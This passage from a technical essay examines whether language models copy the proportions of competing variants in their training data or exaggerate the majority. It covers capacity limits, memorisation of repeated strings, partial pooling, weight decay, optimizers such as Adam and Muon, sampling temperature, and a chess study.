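The formula also predicts how the threshold frequency changes with model size. To test this, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups of different frequencies and found the frequency below which each model's accuracy fell under 80%. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. The formula predicts a power of 1.283, using α = 0.283 from their fit to the loss on web text. At the measured rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare.

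They found a similar relationship for real facts in the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how common each fact was. The slope varied between families, and page views are only a rough guide to frequency in training text.

### Forgetting between appearances

The knapsack argument assumes that training finds the best use of a model's capacity. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) show that small models can fail to learn a rare task even when some setting of their parameters would solve it. Each example of the task moves the parameters slightly towards solving it, but in a small model, updates from more common material undo this change before the task appears again. A large model learns the common material well, so that material then produces only weak updates, and the changes from the rare task can accumulate.

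Huang and colleagues trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with two artificial tasks, one of which was comparing pairs of tokens by a hidden ordering. Examples of a task appeared at rates from about 1,000 per batch of training text to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the tasks at the lower rates.

In another experiment, the researchers kept the total number of examples constant and varied their spacing, from one example in every batch to 100 examples in every hundredth batch. Models learned the task less well when the gaps were longer. An exact proportional learner would have learned it equally well with either spacing, because the proportions in the corpus were the same.

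### Repeated strings

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) measured how often language models reproduce their training text. They generated text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and counted exact copies of 100-character strings. A string present ten times in the training data appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often as a string present once. They had expected "calibrated" generation, in which a string twice as common in the training data would appear twice as often in the output.

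The flexible conformity rule would need an exponent of 3 to turn a tenfold difference into a thousandfold one. But a conformist learner produces the most common variants more often than they appear in the corpus, whereas these models reproduced even heavily repeated strings less often than exact copying would. Only about one in 1,000 generated strings of this length was a copy, so almost all the probability lost by the training strings went to new text.

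A modest difference at each token can produce a ratio this large. A string of 100 characters is about 25 tokens. Suppose the model starts both strings in proportion to their frequency, but continues the single-copy string correctly with a probability of 0.75 per token and the ten-copy string with a probability of 0.90. It then completes the single-copy string 0.08% of the time and the ten-copy string 7% of the time, a ratio of about 95. Because it also starts the ten-copy string ten times as often, it generates that string about 950 times as often as the single-copy string, although it generates both less often than they appear in the corpus.

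This cannot be the full explanation. The same difference over 50 tokens would give a ratio of about 91,000, but Kandpal and colleagues found curves of nearly the same shape for strings of different lengths. All-or-nothing storage would fit that result better. If a model had stored 0.01% of the single-copy strings and 1% of the ten-copy strings, and reproduced the stored ones in proportion to their number of copies, the ratio would be 1,000 at any length. The published averages do not show how much each process contributes.

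The pattern appeared at every model size tested. It also appeared under plain sampling, so it did not come from a sampling setting that favours likely tokens. Larger models produced more copies at all levels of repetition, and training one model for twice as many passes roughly tripled the number of copies at all levels.

Exact matching tests whether wording survives, which is stricter than testing whether a variant survives. A model that restates a rare claim in different words scores zero, even if it makes the claim as often as the corpus does.

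### Number of copies and share of the corpus

Within a single corpus, a string's share of the corpus rises with its number of copies, so Kandpal's comparison cannot separate the two. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *HUBBLE* by putting the same material into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts up to 256 times each, and trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

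When the number of copies was the same, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised nearly every kind of material less well in the larger corpus, where the material's share was a fifth as large. What a model retains therefore depends on more than the number of copies. Gu's smaller model, a more extreme example, failed to learn biographies it had seen 3,000 times.

Memorisation also depends on when the material appears in training. Wei and colleagues also trained 1-billion-parameter models in which they varied the timing of the inserted material but kept the number of copies and their share of the corpus the same. When the material appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised it. When it appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when the copies were spread throughout.

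These results support Huang and colleagues' account, in which later training erases material that does not recur. The same process may contribute to the difference between the two corpora, because copies in the larger one were also further apart. Model size also matters, since the 8-billion-parameter model memorised material after fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter model did.

### What a model produces in place of an unlearned fact

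If a model has not learned where someone was born, it still has to give every city some probability. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied this during training, also using invented biographies. Their model first learned how common each attribute value was across the biographies. Its loss then stayed for a long time at the level of an ideal learner that knows these frequencies but nothing about any individual. At that stage, if 3% of the biographies give Chicago as the birthplace, the model gives Chicago a probability of about 3% for everyone.

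This is still proportional copying, but of the population's frequencies instead of each person's. Greedy decoding would assign everyone the most common city, which can look like an extreme preference for the majority.

Models do not always keep falling back on overall frequencies when they lack a fact. As soon as the model began to learn about individuals, it also began assigning specific wrong values to people who were not in its training data. It was less confident about these values than about those for people it had learned about, but more confident than the overall frequencies justified. A model that lacks a fact can therefore produce a value that is neither correct nor especially common.

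Sometimes a model replaces a rare pattern with a more common one. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) describes small transformers trained on two kinds of sequence. Each symbol depended on the previous one in the simple kind and on the previous three in the complex kind. As the simple kind's share of training rose, the complex kind became harder for the models to learn, and they tended to treat complex sequences as simple ones. Larger batches, which contained a greater number of complex sequences at each step, reduced the problem. The narrowest model learned only the simple kind.

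This result comes closer to conformity because the common pattern spread beyond its share. But the common pattern was also the simpler one, so content bias could explain the result. Conformity would require the complex pattern to also spread beyond its share when it was in the majority.

*Predictable Confabulations* also cites a "law of knowledge overshadowing", proposed by Yin and colleagues, under which common knowledge suppresses the recall of related rare facts. This could favour a majority variant if the common and rare facts are rival answers to the same question. If they concern different people, however, the model is confusing one context with another, and each context may have had only one answer in the training data.

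### Rare contexts and minority variants

Gu's curves and transmission curves have different horizontal axes. In Gu's corpus, every biography of a given person names the same birth city, so that city makes up 100% of the answers in its context however rarely the person appears. The frequency of the context varies while the split of answers within it stays fixed, so a threshold in Gu's curves is not evidence of an S-shaped transmission curve.

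The two frequencies interact when a rare context has competing answers. Suppose there are 100 equally common cities, and 70% of the passages about one person name city A while 30% name city B. A model that has stored nothing about the person gives each city 1%, for a loss of 4.61 nats. Storing the identity of A takes 6.64 bits and lets the model give A 70% and spread 30% over the other 99 cities, which reduces the loss to 1.99 nats. Storing B as well takes almost the same capacity again but reduces the loss by less, to 0.61 nats.

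Each stored bit about A therefore lowers the loss by about 0.57 bits per occurrence of the context, and each bit about B by 0.30. For B to be worth storing, the context must be about 1.9 times as common as it has to be for A. At frequencies between these two thresholds, the best learner that can store only whole cities keeps the majority variant and loses the minority one. The table compares the possible outcomes with full conformity, in percentages.

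| Learner | City A | City B | Other cities | A's share of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has stored neither | 1 | 1 | 98 | 50 |
| Has stored only A | 70 | 0.3 | 29.7 | 99.6 |
| Has stored both | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Fully conformist, D = 1 | 78.4 | 21.6 | 0 | 78.4 |

In the second row, B has almost disappeared, but A's probability still equals its corpus share. The missing probability has gone to cities that nobody named. An experimenter who compared only A and B would infer extreme conformity from this row and anticonformity from the first. Small models in Krestnikov's tests similarly assigned probability to wrong solutions that were not in the corpus.

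A slot with only two possible fillers, such as "color" and "colour", has no third option to absorb the missing probability. If the model cannot store the split for a rare context, it may use the overall split instead, which can raise or lower the local majority. If "color" has an overall share of 90%, a context where its share is 60% would move up to 90%. A context where its share is 20% would also move to 90%, reversing the local majority, whereas conformity would have lowered the 20%.

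The calculation suggests that contexts with more possible continuations should be harder for a small model to match. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) reports this pattern for OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 13 billion parameters. Among contexts of similar estimated frequency, the smaller model's probabilities differed more from the larger model's when many next tokens were plausible. Because the comparison treats the larger model as the true distribution, it can't show whether either model overstates the probability of the most common continuation.

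### Experiments with competing variants

Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, changed the proportions of competing variants while keeping the rest of the corpus the same. They trained models with 11.5 million parameters on simple children's stories in which girls' names are usually followed by the pronoun "she". They then replaced a chosen fraction of these pronouns with "he" and trained new models. On a separate set of prompts such as "Sue cried because", they measured the average difference between the log probabilities of "she" and "he". This difference can be converted into the approximate share of outputs that would be "she".

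| Pronouns changed to "he" | "She" in the corpus | Log-probability difference (nats) | Implied output share of "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | +3.68 | 98% |
| 43.7% | 50% | +0.27 | 57% |
| 64.5% | 32% | −0.38 | 41% |
| All | 0% | −2.99 | 5% |

Full conformity would have reduced the 32% share to about 24%, but the model's output was higher than the corpus share. The first row looks more conformist, since full conformity would turn 89% into about 97%. But the corpus count includes any "he" that came first within 16 tokens of a girl's name, even if it referred to someone else, so the share of "she" in contexts like the test prompts was probably above 89%. Applying the same replacements to the unedited model's 98% gives expected shares of 55%, 35% and 0%, which are fairly close to the measured 57%, 41% and 5%.

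The evidence favours roughly proportional copying over conformity, but it is limited. Each row averages at most three training runs, and an average of log probabilities hides differences between prompts. In two of the three runs with 64.5% of pronouns changed, the models also lost unrelated abilities, so Li and Sreedhar excluded the behavioural result for that condition.

They also varied how often "an" rather than "a" appeared before vowels. As the share of "an" fell from 96% to 48%, 32%, 24%, 10% and 0%, accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.67, 0.49, 0.29, 0.13 and 0. Accuracy here is the share of test items on which the model gave "an" the higher probability, so, like the comparisons won in Krestnikov's tests, it cannot be used to distinguish proportional from conformist copying. The intermediate scores show only that the model's preferences varied between items.

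The difference between accuracy and output share matters even more for models trained on web text. These models learned to write "she" after a girl's name with an accuracy of 0.94, but their accuracy later fell to nearly zero although the training data had not changed. The average log-probability difference between "she" and "he" at the end was −0.52 nats, which implies that the models still gave "she" about 37% of the probability shared by the two pronouns. In a simple count of word pairs in the web text, "she" made up just under a third of the uses of the two pronouns. The models had therefore returned to roughly the general proportions, while the accuracy score suggested that "he" had taken over completely. Among the public Pythia models, the smallest lost the rule most completely, and models with at least 410 million parameters kept it.

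Li and Sreedhar could not restore the rule by adding sentences in which other girls' names led to "she", even when these sentences greatly outnumbered those with "he". The test used different names, so the model had to generalise from the added ones. Adding examples of a variant may not be enough to restore it in every context where developers want it.

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026, *When the Wrong Key Wins*) further trained three existing models on competing associations for invented people, at five levels of imbalance. In all three, preference for an association rose with exposure to it, though by very different amounts. The study measured differences in length-adjusted log likelihood between candidate answers, not the probabilities of all possible answers, so its results show that frequency matters but not whether the models exaggerate differences in frequency.

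Training can also bias a model towards some sources when sources conflict. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on conflicting biographies, with equal numbers of copies of each version. The model gave facts from newspaper-style biographies a higher probability than facts from novel-style ones in 64% of comparisons. In another experiment, two invented newspapers gave conflicting accounts of a set of people, and most of the other biographies agreed with one of the newspapers. The model then favoured that newspaper's claims about new people, for whom the two newspapers had one biography each.

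A proportional learner could also produce this result, even though it might look like following a majority. In the training data, neutral biographies usually agreed with the first newspaper, and the test used neutral sentences. The model could have learned how often such sentences agree with each source and applied that frequency to the new people. An experiment on conformity therefore needs to give both variants the same mix of sources.

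*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) pairs contradictory biographies for 1,000 people in an even split, so it cannot test for conformity. A decisive experiment would give each invented person two rival birth cities, in splits from 10/90 to 90/10, and randomly choose which city was more common. It would also vary the size of the model and how often each person appeared, from well below the model's threshold to well above it. Researchers would measure the probabilities the model gave to each city and to all other answers after neutral prompts. If limited capacity were the only cause of distortion, the majority city would not receive more than its corpus share on average, and the minority city's probability would recover toward its share as the person became more common or the model grew. A conformist model would give the majority city more than its share even for people it had seen often enough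 to learn both answers.

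## Unfinished training and borrowing from similar contexts

Even a model with enough capacity to store a rare context's proportions may not have learned them by the time training stops. Until it has learned them, it predicts much as it would in similar contexts. As with limited capacity, this borrowing can strengthen, weaken or reverse a local majority.

### Broad patterns come first

A toy model shows why a model learns group patterns before local ones. Its score for variant A is the sum of two parameters, one shared by a group of contexts and one used in a single context. The group supplies 1,000 occurrences, 80% of them A. The single context supplies ten of these, three of them A. If the model starts by giving A a probability of 50%, the average upward push on the shared parameter is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The single context pushes its own parameter down by 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, but in just 1% of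 the occurrences, so the average push is 0.002. The shared parameter therefore initially moves 150 times as fast. The model gives A nearly 80% in the rare context long before it learns that A is the minority there.

Real networks don't divide their parameters so neatly, but they learn in a similar order. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined 1,418 snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Early in training, the models' predictions followed the overall frequency of each word. Later they followed how often a word came after the previous word, then after the previous two, and so on up to the previous four. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) had already reported the first two steps. Nothing in the design of BERT and GPT-2, two of the models it tested, favours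 adjacent words, so the order may come from the prediction task itself.

The early habits never disappear completely. Even late in training, Michaelov's models gave common words more probability than the frequencies of five-word sequences would justify, and small models did so more than large ones. This is not necessarily a mistake. Many five-word sequences are too rare for reliable counts, and a good predictor should then give some weight to a word's overall frequency.

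Models learn facts in a similar order. The biography model of Zucchet and colleagues first learned how common each birthplace was in the whole population. It then stayed on a plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. When some people appeared much more often than others, the plateau was shorter, but the model learned facts about the rest more slowly. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports that during such a plateau, models had already learned the stock phrases of the biographies but had barely begun to learn from the names.

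Borrowing can also help with rare facts. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested snapshots of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. After about 125 billion tokens, the logarithm of a fact's frequency already correlated at 0.95 with the rate of correct answers. Yet the model knew some facts that were rare in a given language, mostly because they were common in English. This transfer happened mainly early in training and was largely limited to certain kinds of fact involving names.

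### The partial-pooling estimate

Statisticians borrow from similar contexts on purpose when they have little data about the one that interests them. A simple form of the method, called partial pooling, is

estimate = (n × local share + k × group share) / (n + k),

where n is the number of times the context occurs. The group's share counts as much as k extra observations would. The best k is the variance of single observations within a context divided by the variance of the true shares between contexts, so it is large when the contexts in a group behave alike.

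The table uses k = 10 and a group share of 80%, and all its values are percentages. Five occurrences cannot split exactly 30:70, so each local share is best read as an average over many such contexts.

| Local share of A | Estimate, n = 5 | Estimate, n = 20 | Estimate, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 63.3 | 46.7 | 34.5 |
| 60 | 73.3 | 66.7 | 61.8 |
| 95 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 93.6 |

With five occurrences, a local minority practice at 30% is estimated at 63%, a majority, because the wider group favours it. A 60% majority also grows, as it would under conformity, but a 95% majority shrinks to 85%. With 100 occurrences, all three estimates are close to the local shares.

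The same learner, following one rule, can get a different diagnosis if a researcher measures frequency across the group instead of in the local context. The 85% output looks anticonformist against the local share of 95%, but conformist against the group's 80%, with a D of about 0.5. The 63% output looks like giving in to the majority against the local 30%, but anticonformist against the group's 80%, with a D of about −1.7.

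A transmission curve can separate pooling from conformity if every context on it occurs equally often. Pooling then gives a straight line with slope n/(n + k), which is one third for n = 5. The line crosses the diagonal at the group's share, here 80%, whereas a conformist's S-shaped curve crosses at one half. If the group is evenly split, the pooling line also crosses at one half, but its shallow slope makes the learner look anticonformist. In either case, the line should approach the diagonal as contexts become more frequent.

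### GPT-2 and an artificial language

Kapatsinski (2026), in *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*, tested whether a transformer borrows in this way. Every string in an artificial language consisted of a context word, then X or Y, then A or B. One of the middle words could follow ten context words and the other could follow 100. Context word frequencies followed Zipf's law, as word frequencies do in natural text, so the tenth most common word appeared about a tenth as often as the most common one.

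The probability of A depended on the middle word and on a random adjustment for each context word. For each setting, Kapatsinski generated 50 sets of 1,000 strings and trained GPT-2 on each set. The context words were new to the model, so its earlier training gave it no information about how they differed. For comparison, Kapatsinski fitted a hierarchical regression, which performs partial pooling, to the same strings.

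After one epoch (one pass through the strings), GPT-2 had learned the difference between X and Y but treated all context words before the same middle word alike. By epoch 20, it distinguished between those context words. The influence of the group fell throughout training, though some remained at epoch 50. As the formula predicts, GPT-2 relied more on the group when a context was rare and when the contexts in a group behaved alike.

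Both GPT-2 and the regression also pooled more when a group contained many different context words. The simple formula has no term for this, but the effect makes sense because a pattern shared by 100 contexts is better evidence about another context than one shared by ten.

GPT-2's probabilities were closest to the true ones at around epoch 11, when it relied on group and local shares about as much as the regression did. In a statistical model of the predictions, the group's share had a coefficient of 2.88 for GPT-2 and 2.68 for the regression, and the local share had a coefficient of 1.41 for GPT-2 and 1.34 for the regression. The regression generally remained more accurate, but it had an advantage because the language came from exactly the kind of process it assumes.

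### Copying the sample or the writers

Training beyond epoch 11 brought GPT-2 closer to the proportions in its training strings but further from the probabilities that generated them, because those proportions contain sampling error. Suppose a context has a true share of 70% and occurs five times. The observed share can only be a multiple of 20%, and it typically misses the true share by about 20 percentage points. With k = 10 and a group share of 80%, the pooled estimate typically misses by just under 10 points.

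A model that memorises contexts seen only once becomes certain of what it saw in each one. If A's true share is 70% in many such contexts, about 70% of them will contain A and 30% will contain B, so the model gives A an average probability of about 70% across them. Its certainty in each context can look like extreme conformity, but the model has copied the corpus in exact proportion, including the noise.

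Pooling is less useful when writers' habits are nearly fixed. For example, English words tend to take either "-ness" or "-ity" consistently, so a single occurrence strongly predicts the next. In preliminary simulations with more sharply divided probabilities, GPT-2's accuracy came closer to the regression's (about 93% against 96%). Too much training still worsened its fit to the true probabilities.

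Developers seldom train large models on a whole corpus dozens of times, so the position of the peak at epoch 11 does not carry over to these models. Kapatsinski argues that a larger corpus from the same grammar would have the same effect as more epochs. This is plausible for the shift from group to local evidence but not for the decline in accuracy, because new strings would bring the observed shares closer to the true ones, while repeated passes keep the same sampling errors. Natural text also keeps introducing new contexts, so even a huge corpus contains many that are too rare to learn from on their own.

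### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks a model's parameters slightly towards zero at every training step. Developers use it to limit overfitting and keep training stable. The shrinkage does not depend on how often training examples involve a parameter, but rare patterns produce fewer updates to counteract it, so they are harder for the model to retain.

In the toy model above, weight decay leads back to partial pooling. Add a penalty of λ/2 times the square of the context's own parameter c, and leave the shared parameter free. If the context supplies n of the group's N occurrences, the data and the penalty balance when

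(n/N) × (local share − output) = λc.

When c is small, the output differs from the group's share g by about g(1 − g)c. Substituting this gives the partial-pooling formula, with k = λN / [g(1 − g)]. Stronger decay therefore increases k and keeps the output for rare contexts closer to the group's share. The result is approximate and assumes plain gradient descent. AdamW, which many developers use, applies decay separately from its adjusted gradients, so the equation is only a guide to what happens in large models.

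In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) measured how weight decay affects rare tokens. They trained models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews at several strengths of weight decay. Besides the average loss, they calculated a balanced loss in which every token in the vocabulary counts equally, however rare.

| Weight decay | Average loss | Balanced loss |
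|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 |
| 0.3 | 0.054 | 0.078 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.163 |

Between the first and last rows, the average loss rises by a third and the balanced loss more than doubles. Rare tokens account for most of the difference, which a developer who watched only the average loss could easily miss. It is even harder to see in accuracy, which falls only from 98.80% to 98.71% when balanced across tokens in the same way.

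Pinto and colleagues also use a simplified theoretical model to show that the problem need not come from stopping training too early. In that model, even the best solution ignores every token below a certain frequency, and this cut-off rises with the square of the decay strength.

Unlike models in large training runs, the models in these experiments had almost memorised the reviews they were trained on. Their average loss of 0.05 means that they typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 95%. The damage to rare tokens was also small at a decay of 0.1, a common setting.

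Later work suggests that the benefit of weight decay depends on how often training repeats its data. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), ordinary language models with 1 billion parameters gained nothing from weight decay during a single pass through 96 billion tokens, and learned faster without it. When the models instead trained on the same 1 billion tokens 96 times, removing weight decay severely worsened their predictions of new text. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that weight decay values below 0.1 barely changed the pretraining loss, while values from 0.1 to 3 could raise or lower it. The best value fell as training grew longer.

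Both studies judged the models by average loss or benchmark scores, so they do not show that rare tokens were unharmed. Some developers also exempt part of the model from weight decay. According to *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (2026), OLMo 2 exempted only the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input. This was done for stability, but it also prevents decay from shrinking the embeddings of rare tokens between appearances.

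Average loss can hide large changes in the loss on rare words, even when weight decay stays the same. In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, Kim (2025) trained models that differed only in the size of their token vocabulary. Enlarging it from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens lowered the average loss of a model with 85 million parameters from 3.18 to 3.14 nats. Loss fell by about 0.1 nats on the 2,500 most common words but rose from 11.2 to 13.4 on the rarest 20,000, a roughly ninefold drop in their typical probability. Models with 450 million parameters showed the same trade-off. A developer who chose the vocabulary by average loss would therefore get much worse predictions of rare words.

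### The optimizer

The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes in a model's parameters. Plain gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient, so rare tokens get small updates. Raising the step size to compensate makes training unstable for the common tokens. Adam, for many years the standard optimizer for language models, divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so parameters with small gradients can move about as fast as the others.

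In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024), Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text and sorted the tokens into ten frequency groups, each covering about a tenth of the data. Gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam improved on all of them. Gradient descent had the same problem in image recognition when they added about 10,000 rare classes, with five examples each, to ten common ones.

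They proved a version of this result for a simple model in which each class has its own input. Under gradient descent, the loss on a class with frequency π is proportional to 1/(πt) after training time t, so a class a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, a simplified form of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient component, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that does not depend on π. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, estimate that sign descent is about 100 times faster at common vocabulary sizes when word frequencies follow Zipf's law. Their model predicts each word only from the one before it and uses squared error, so the figure does not apply directly to transformers.

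Rare tokens only partly explain Adam's advantage. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, found that well-tuned gradient descent with momentum, which carries over part of each previous update, could perform about as well as Adam when each training step used a small batch of text. Token imbalance alone does not easily explain this, because the tokens are equally imbalanced at every batch size. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) also found that the advantage shifted from gradient descent to Adam as batches grew. Adam kept its advantage even on genetic data with a small vocabulary of nearly equally common symbols. Adam should therefore help most in large training runs, which use large batches.

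However, Adam can create its own bias. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) trained a small network on an artificial language with known probabilities. The bias depended on β₂, which controls how many steps Adam effectively averages over when it tracks the size of past gradients. At β₂ = 0.95, or about 20 steps, training with Adam and AdamW gave rare tokens probabilities far below their frequencies. The average log ratios were −2.72 and −2.25 respectively, which, if these are natural logarithms, means roughly a fifteenth and a tenth of the correct values. At β₂ = 0.999, or about 1,000 steps, the bias was too small to measure.

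Adam's arithmetic suggests how this happens. When a rare token is absent, training pushes its score down very slightly. After a long absence, Adam's running estimate reflects only these tiny pushes, so dividing by it turns them into full-sized steps. When the token appears, the estimate jumps, which limits the upward step. A longer memory keeps the estimate high between appearances and prevents most of the extra downward movement.

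Kim's models used β₂ = 0.95, so this setting is realistic, but the size of the bias in large runs is uncertain. The artificial-language experiment used batches of 256 examples, while the Pythia models trained on about 2 million tokens per step. At that size, a token that makes up one millionth of the text would appear about twice per batch. Only much rarer tokens would be absent for long enough to be affected in the same way.

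Muon, a newer optimizer, reduces the difference between common and rare items further. It treats a layer's weights as a matrix and makes equally large updates in all independent directions of the gradient, so common facts do not dominate the update. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, trained a model with 160 million parameters on questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Gradient descent, Adam and Muon all reached nearly perfect accuracy on the people who appeared often. On those who appeared rarely, Adam did better than gradient descent, and Muon did substantially better than Adam.

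*Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026) notes that Muon has also performed well in large pretraining runs and has beaten Adam when batches are large enough. This makes the choice of optimizer relevant to current models, though better overall performance does not show how accurately a model copies rare variants. Muon's original implementation still uses Adam for the token embeddings and output layer, so any bias Adam introduces there could remain.

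Slow learning of rare tokens can look like conformity, since many minority variants are also rare words. They have different effects when a word is rare in the corpus but usual in its context. For example, "aubergine" may be much less common than "eggplant" overall but still be the majority choice in British recipes. A conformist learner would use it in those recipes even more often than British writers do, whereas a model that had learned the word poorly would use it less often than they do.

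## How sampling and post-training turn proportional learning into majority preference

A model that has learned the exact proportions in its corpus can still produce majority variants more often than they occur there. Sampling can sharpen the model's output probabilities without changing the model, and post-training can change the model itself.

### Temperature as a conformity setting

Temperature, written T, divides every score by T before the program converts the scores into probabilities. This has the same effect as raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. If two variants compete and the model gives the first a share p, the program therefore produces it with probability

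p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1−p)^(1/T)).

Sampling at temperature T follows the flexible conformity rule described earlier, with exponent f = 1/T. Copying is proportional at T = 1, conformist at lower temperatures and anticonformist at higher ones.

The slope of this curve at one half is 1/T, while the slope of Boyd and Richerson's curve is 1 + D/2. The slopes are therefore equal when the temperature is 2/3 and D = 1, and the two curves stay close everywhere else.

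| Share learned | T = 1.5 | T = 1 | T = 2/3 | D = 1 | T = 0.5 | T near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.567 | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.648 | 0.692 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.716 | 0.800 | 0.889 | 0.896 | 0.941 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.812 | 0.900 | 0.964 | 0.972 | 0.988 | 1 |

Lowering the temperature can also amplify a majority far more than the permitted range of D allows. A temperature of about 0.18 turns a 60% majority into 90%. As the temperature nears zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding and the transmission curve approaches a step.

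A temperature of 0.5 squares every variant's share and rescales the results to sum to 100%, so shares of 40%, 30% and 30% become about 47%, 26% and 26%. When there are more than two variants, a variant gains if its share is larger than the sum of the squared shares. Denton and colleagues derived the same condition for conformists with three demonstrators.

Because temperature acts within each context, it strengthens the majority in that context. In the invented corpus of American and British passages, a model sampled at T = 0.5 would write "color" 99% of the time after "fall", 54% after "autumn" and 84% where neither word appears. Its overall share of "color" would rise from 70% to 79%, whereas applying the same temperature directly to the overall share would raise it to 84%. A researcher who looked only at the overall shares would therefore underestimate the sharpening.

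Many developers combine temperature with top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a limit, such as 95%, and discards the rest. If only two variants are possible, a 90/10 split passes through unchanged, but a 96/4 split becomes 100/0. The transmission curve follows the diagonal through the middle and jumps to 0 or 1 at the ends. The cutoff removes some of the probability that models assign to nonsense, but it also removes genuine variants that are rare enough.

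### Wordings and meanings

Lowering the temperature sharpens the probabilities of particular wordings, but readers usually care about meaning. Suppose answer A has 60% of the probability, split equally among three wordings that begin with different words, and answer B has 40% in a single wording. Nakkiran and colleagues define an answer's probability as the sum over all its wordings, so plain sampling gives A 60% of the time. Greedy decoding returns B, because B's wording has 40% and each of A's has only 20%. At T = 0.5, the weights are 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 for A and 0.4² = 0.16 for B, so A falls to 43%.

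If A has k equally likely wordings and B has one, A stays in the majority at temperature T only if its original share is more than k^(1−T) times B's. With three wordings, A needs an original share above 63% at T = 0.5 and above 75% under greedy decoding. This is a content bias towards answers that people phrase in fewer ways. The bias reverses above T = 1, and at T = 2 A's share rises to 68%.

The result also depends on where the wordings diverge, so the same temperature can strengthen or reverse the same majority. If all three versions of A start with the same word, the first choice is 60% to 40% in favor of A, and a temperature of 0.5 raises A to 69%. The later choice among A's three equally likely continuations stays even.

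*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) contrasts this token-by-token method with a temperature applied to whole sequences. Unlike the token-by-token method, a whole-sequence temperature preserves the ranking of complete texts. But it still treats each wording separately, so in the example it would give A 43% wherever the wordings diverged.

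A developer who wants the majority meaning can draw several answers at T = 1, group them by meaning and keep the largest group. With three draws and two possible answers, this is exactly Boyd and Richerson's rule at D = 1, and more draws favour the majority more strongly. The method suits base models, whose answer shares at T = 1 are usually well calibrated.

### Chess players and the majority vote

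Exaggerating the majority can make a model better than the people it learned from. In the theoretical part of their chess study, Zhang and colleagues first show that proportional copying cannot do this if all players contribute equally. At T = 1, an ideal model plays the mixture of its players' moves, so its expected reward is the average of theirs and cannot exceed the best player's. If three players find the right move 50%, 40% and 30% of the time, the model finds it 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues note that a model might do better if players contributed unequally, for example if the stronger players supplied more of the moves where they excel.

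Low temperature removes this limit when the players' mistakes differ. Suppose two players each choose the right move 45% of the time and one particular blunder 55% of the time, but their blunders differ. In an equal mixture of the two, the right move has a probability of 45% and each blunder 27.5%. Greedy decoding therefore always plays the right move, although it is neither player's most frequent choice. Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, but greedy decoding selects the move with the highest average probability rather than counting each player's favourite move.

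To test the theory, they trained models with 50 million parameters on the text of human games from Lichess, a chess website, without giving them a board or the rules. Each model trained only on games by players below a maximum rating (a higher rating means a stronger player), then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. They surpassed their training players only at low temperatures. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players at any temperature tested.

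Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to less varied data. In common positions, the players' moves became more uniform as the rating limit rose, leaving fewer individual errors to cancel out. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player is not just a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. This explanation is plausible and fits the theory, because a majority vote cannot correct a mistake that most players share, but three rating limits are too few to establish it firmly.

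For the weakest model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average estimated chance of winning after a move from 37.8% to 40.0%. The gain was concentrated in a few positions, and exceeded 5 percentage points in some. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

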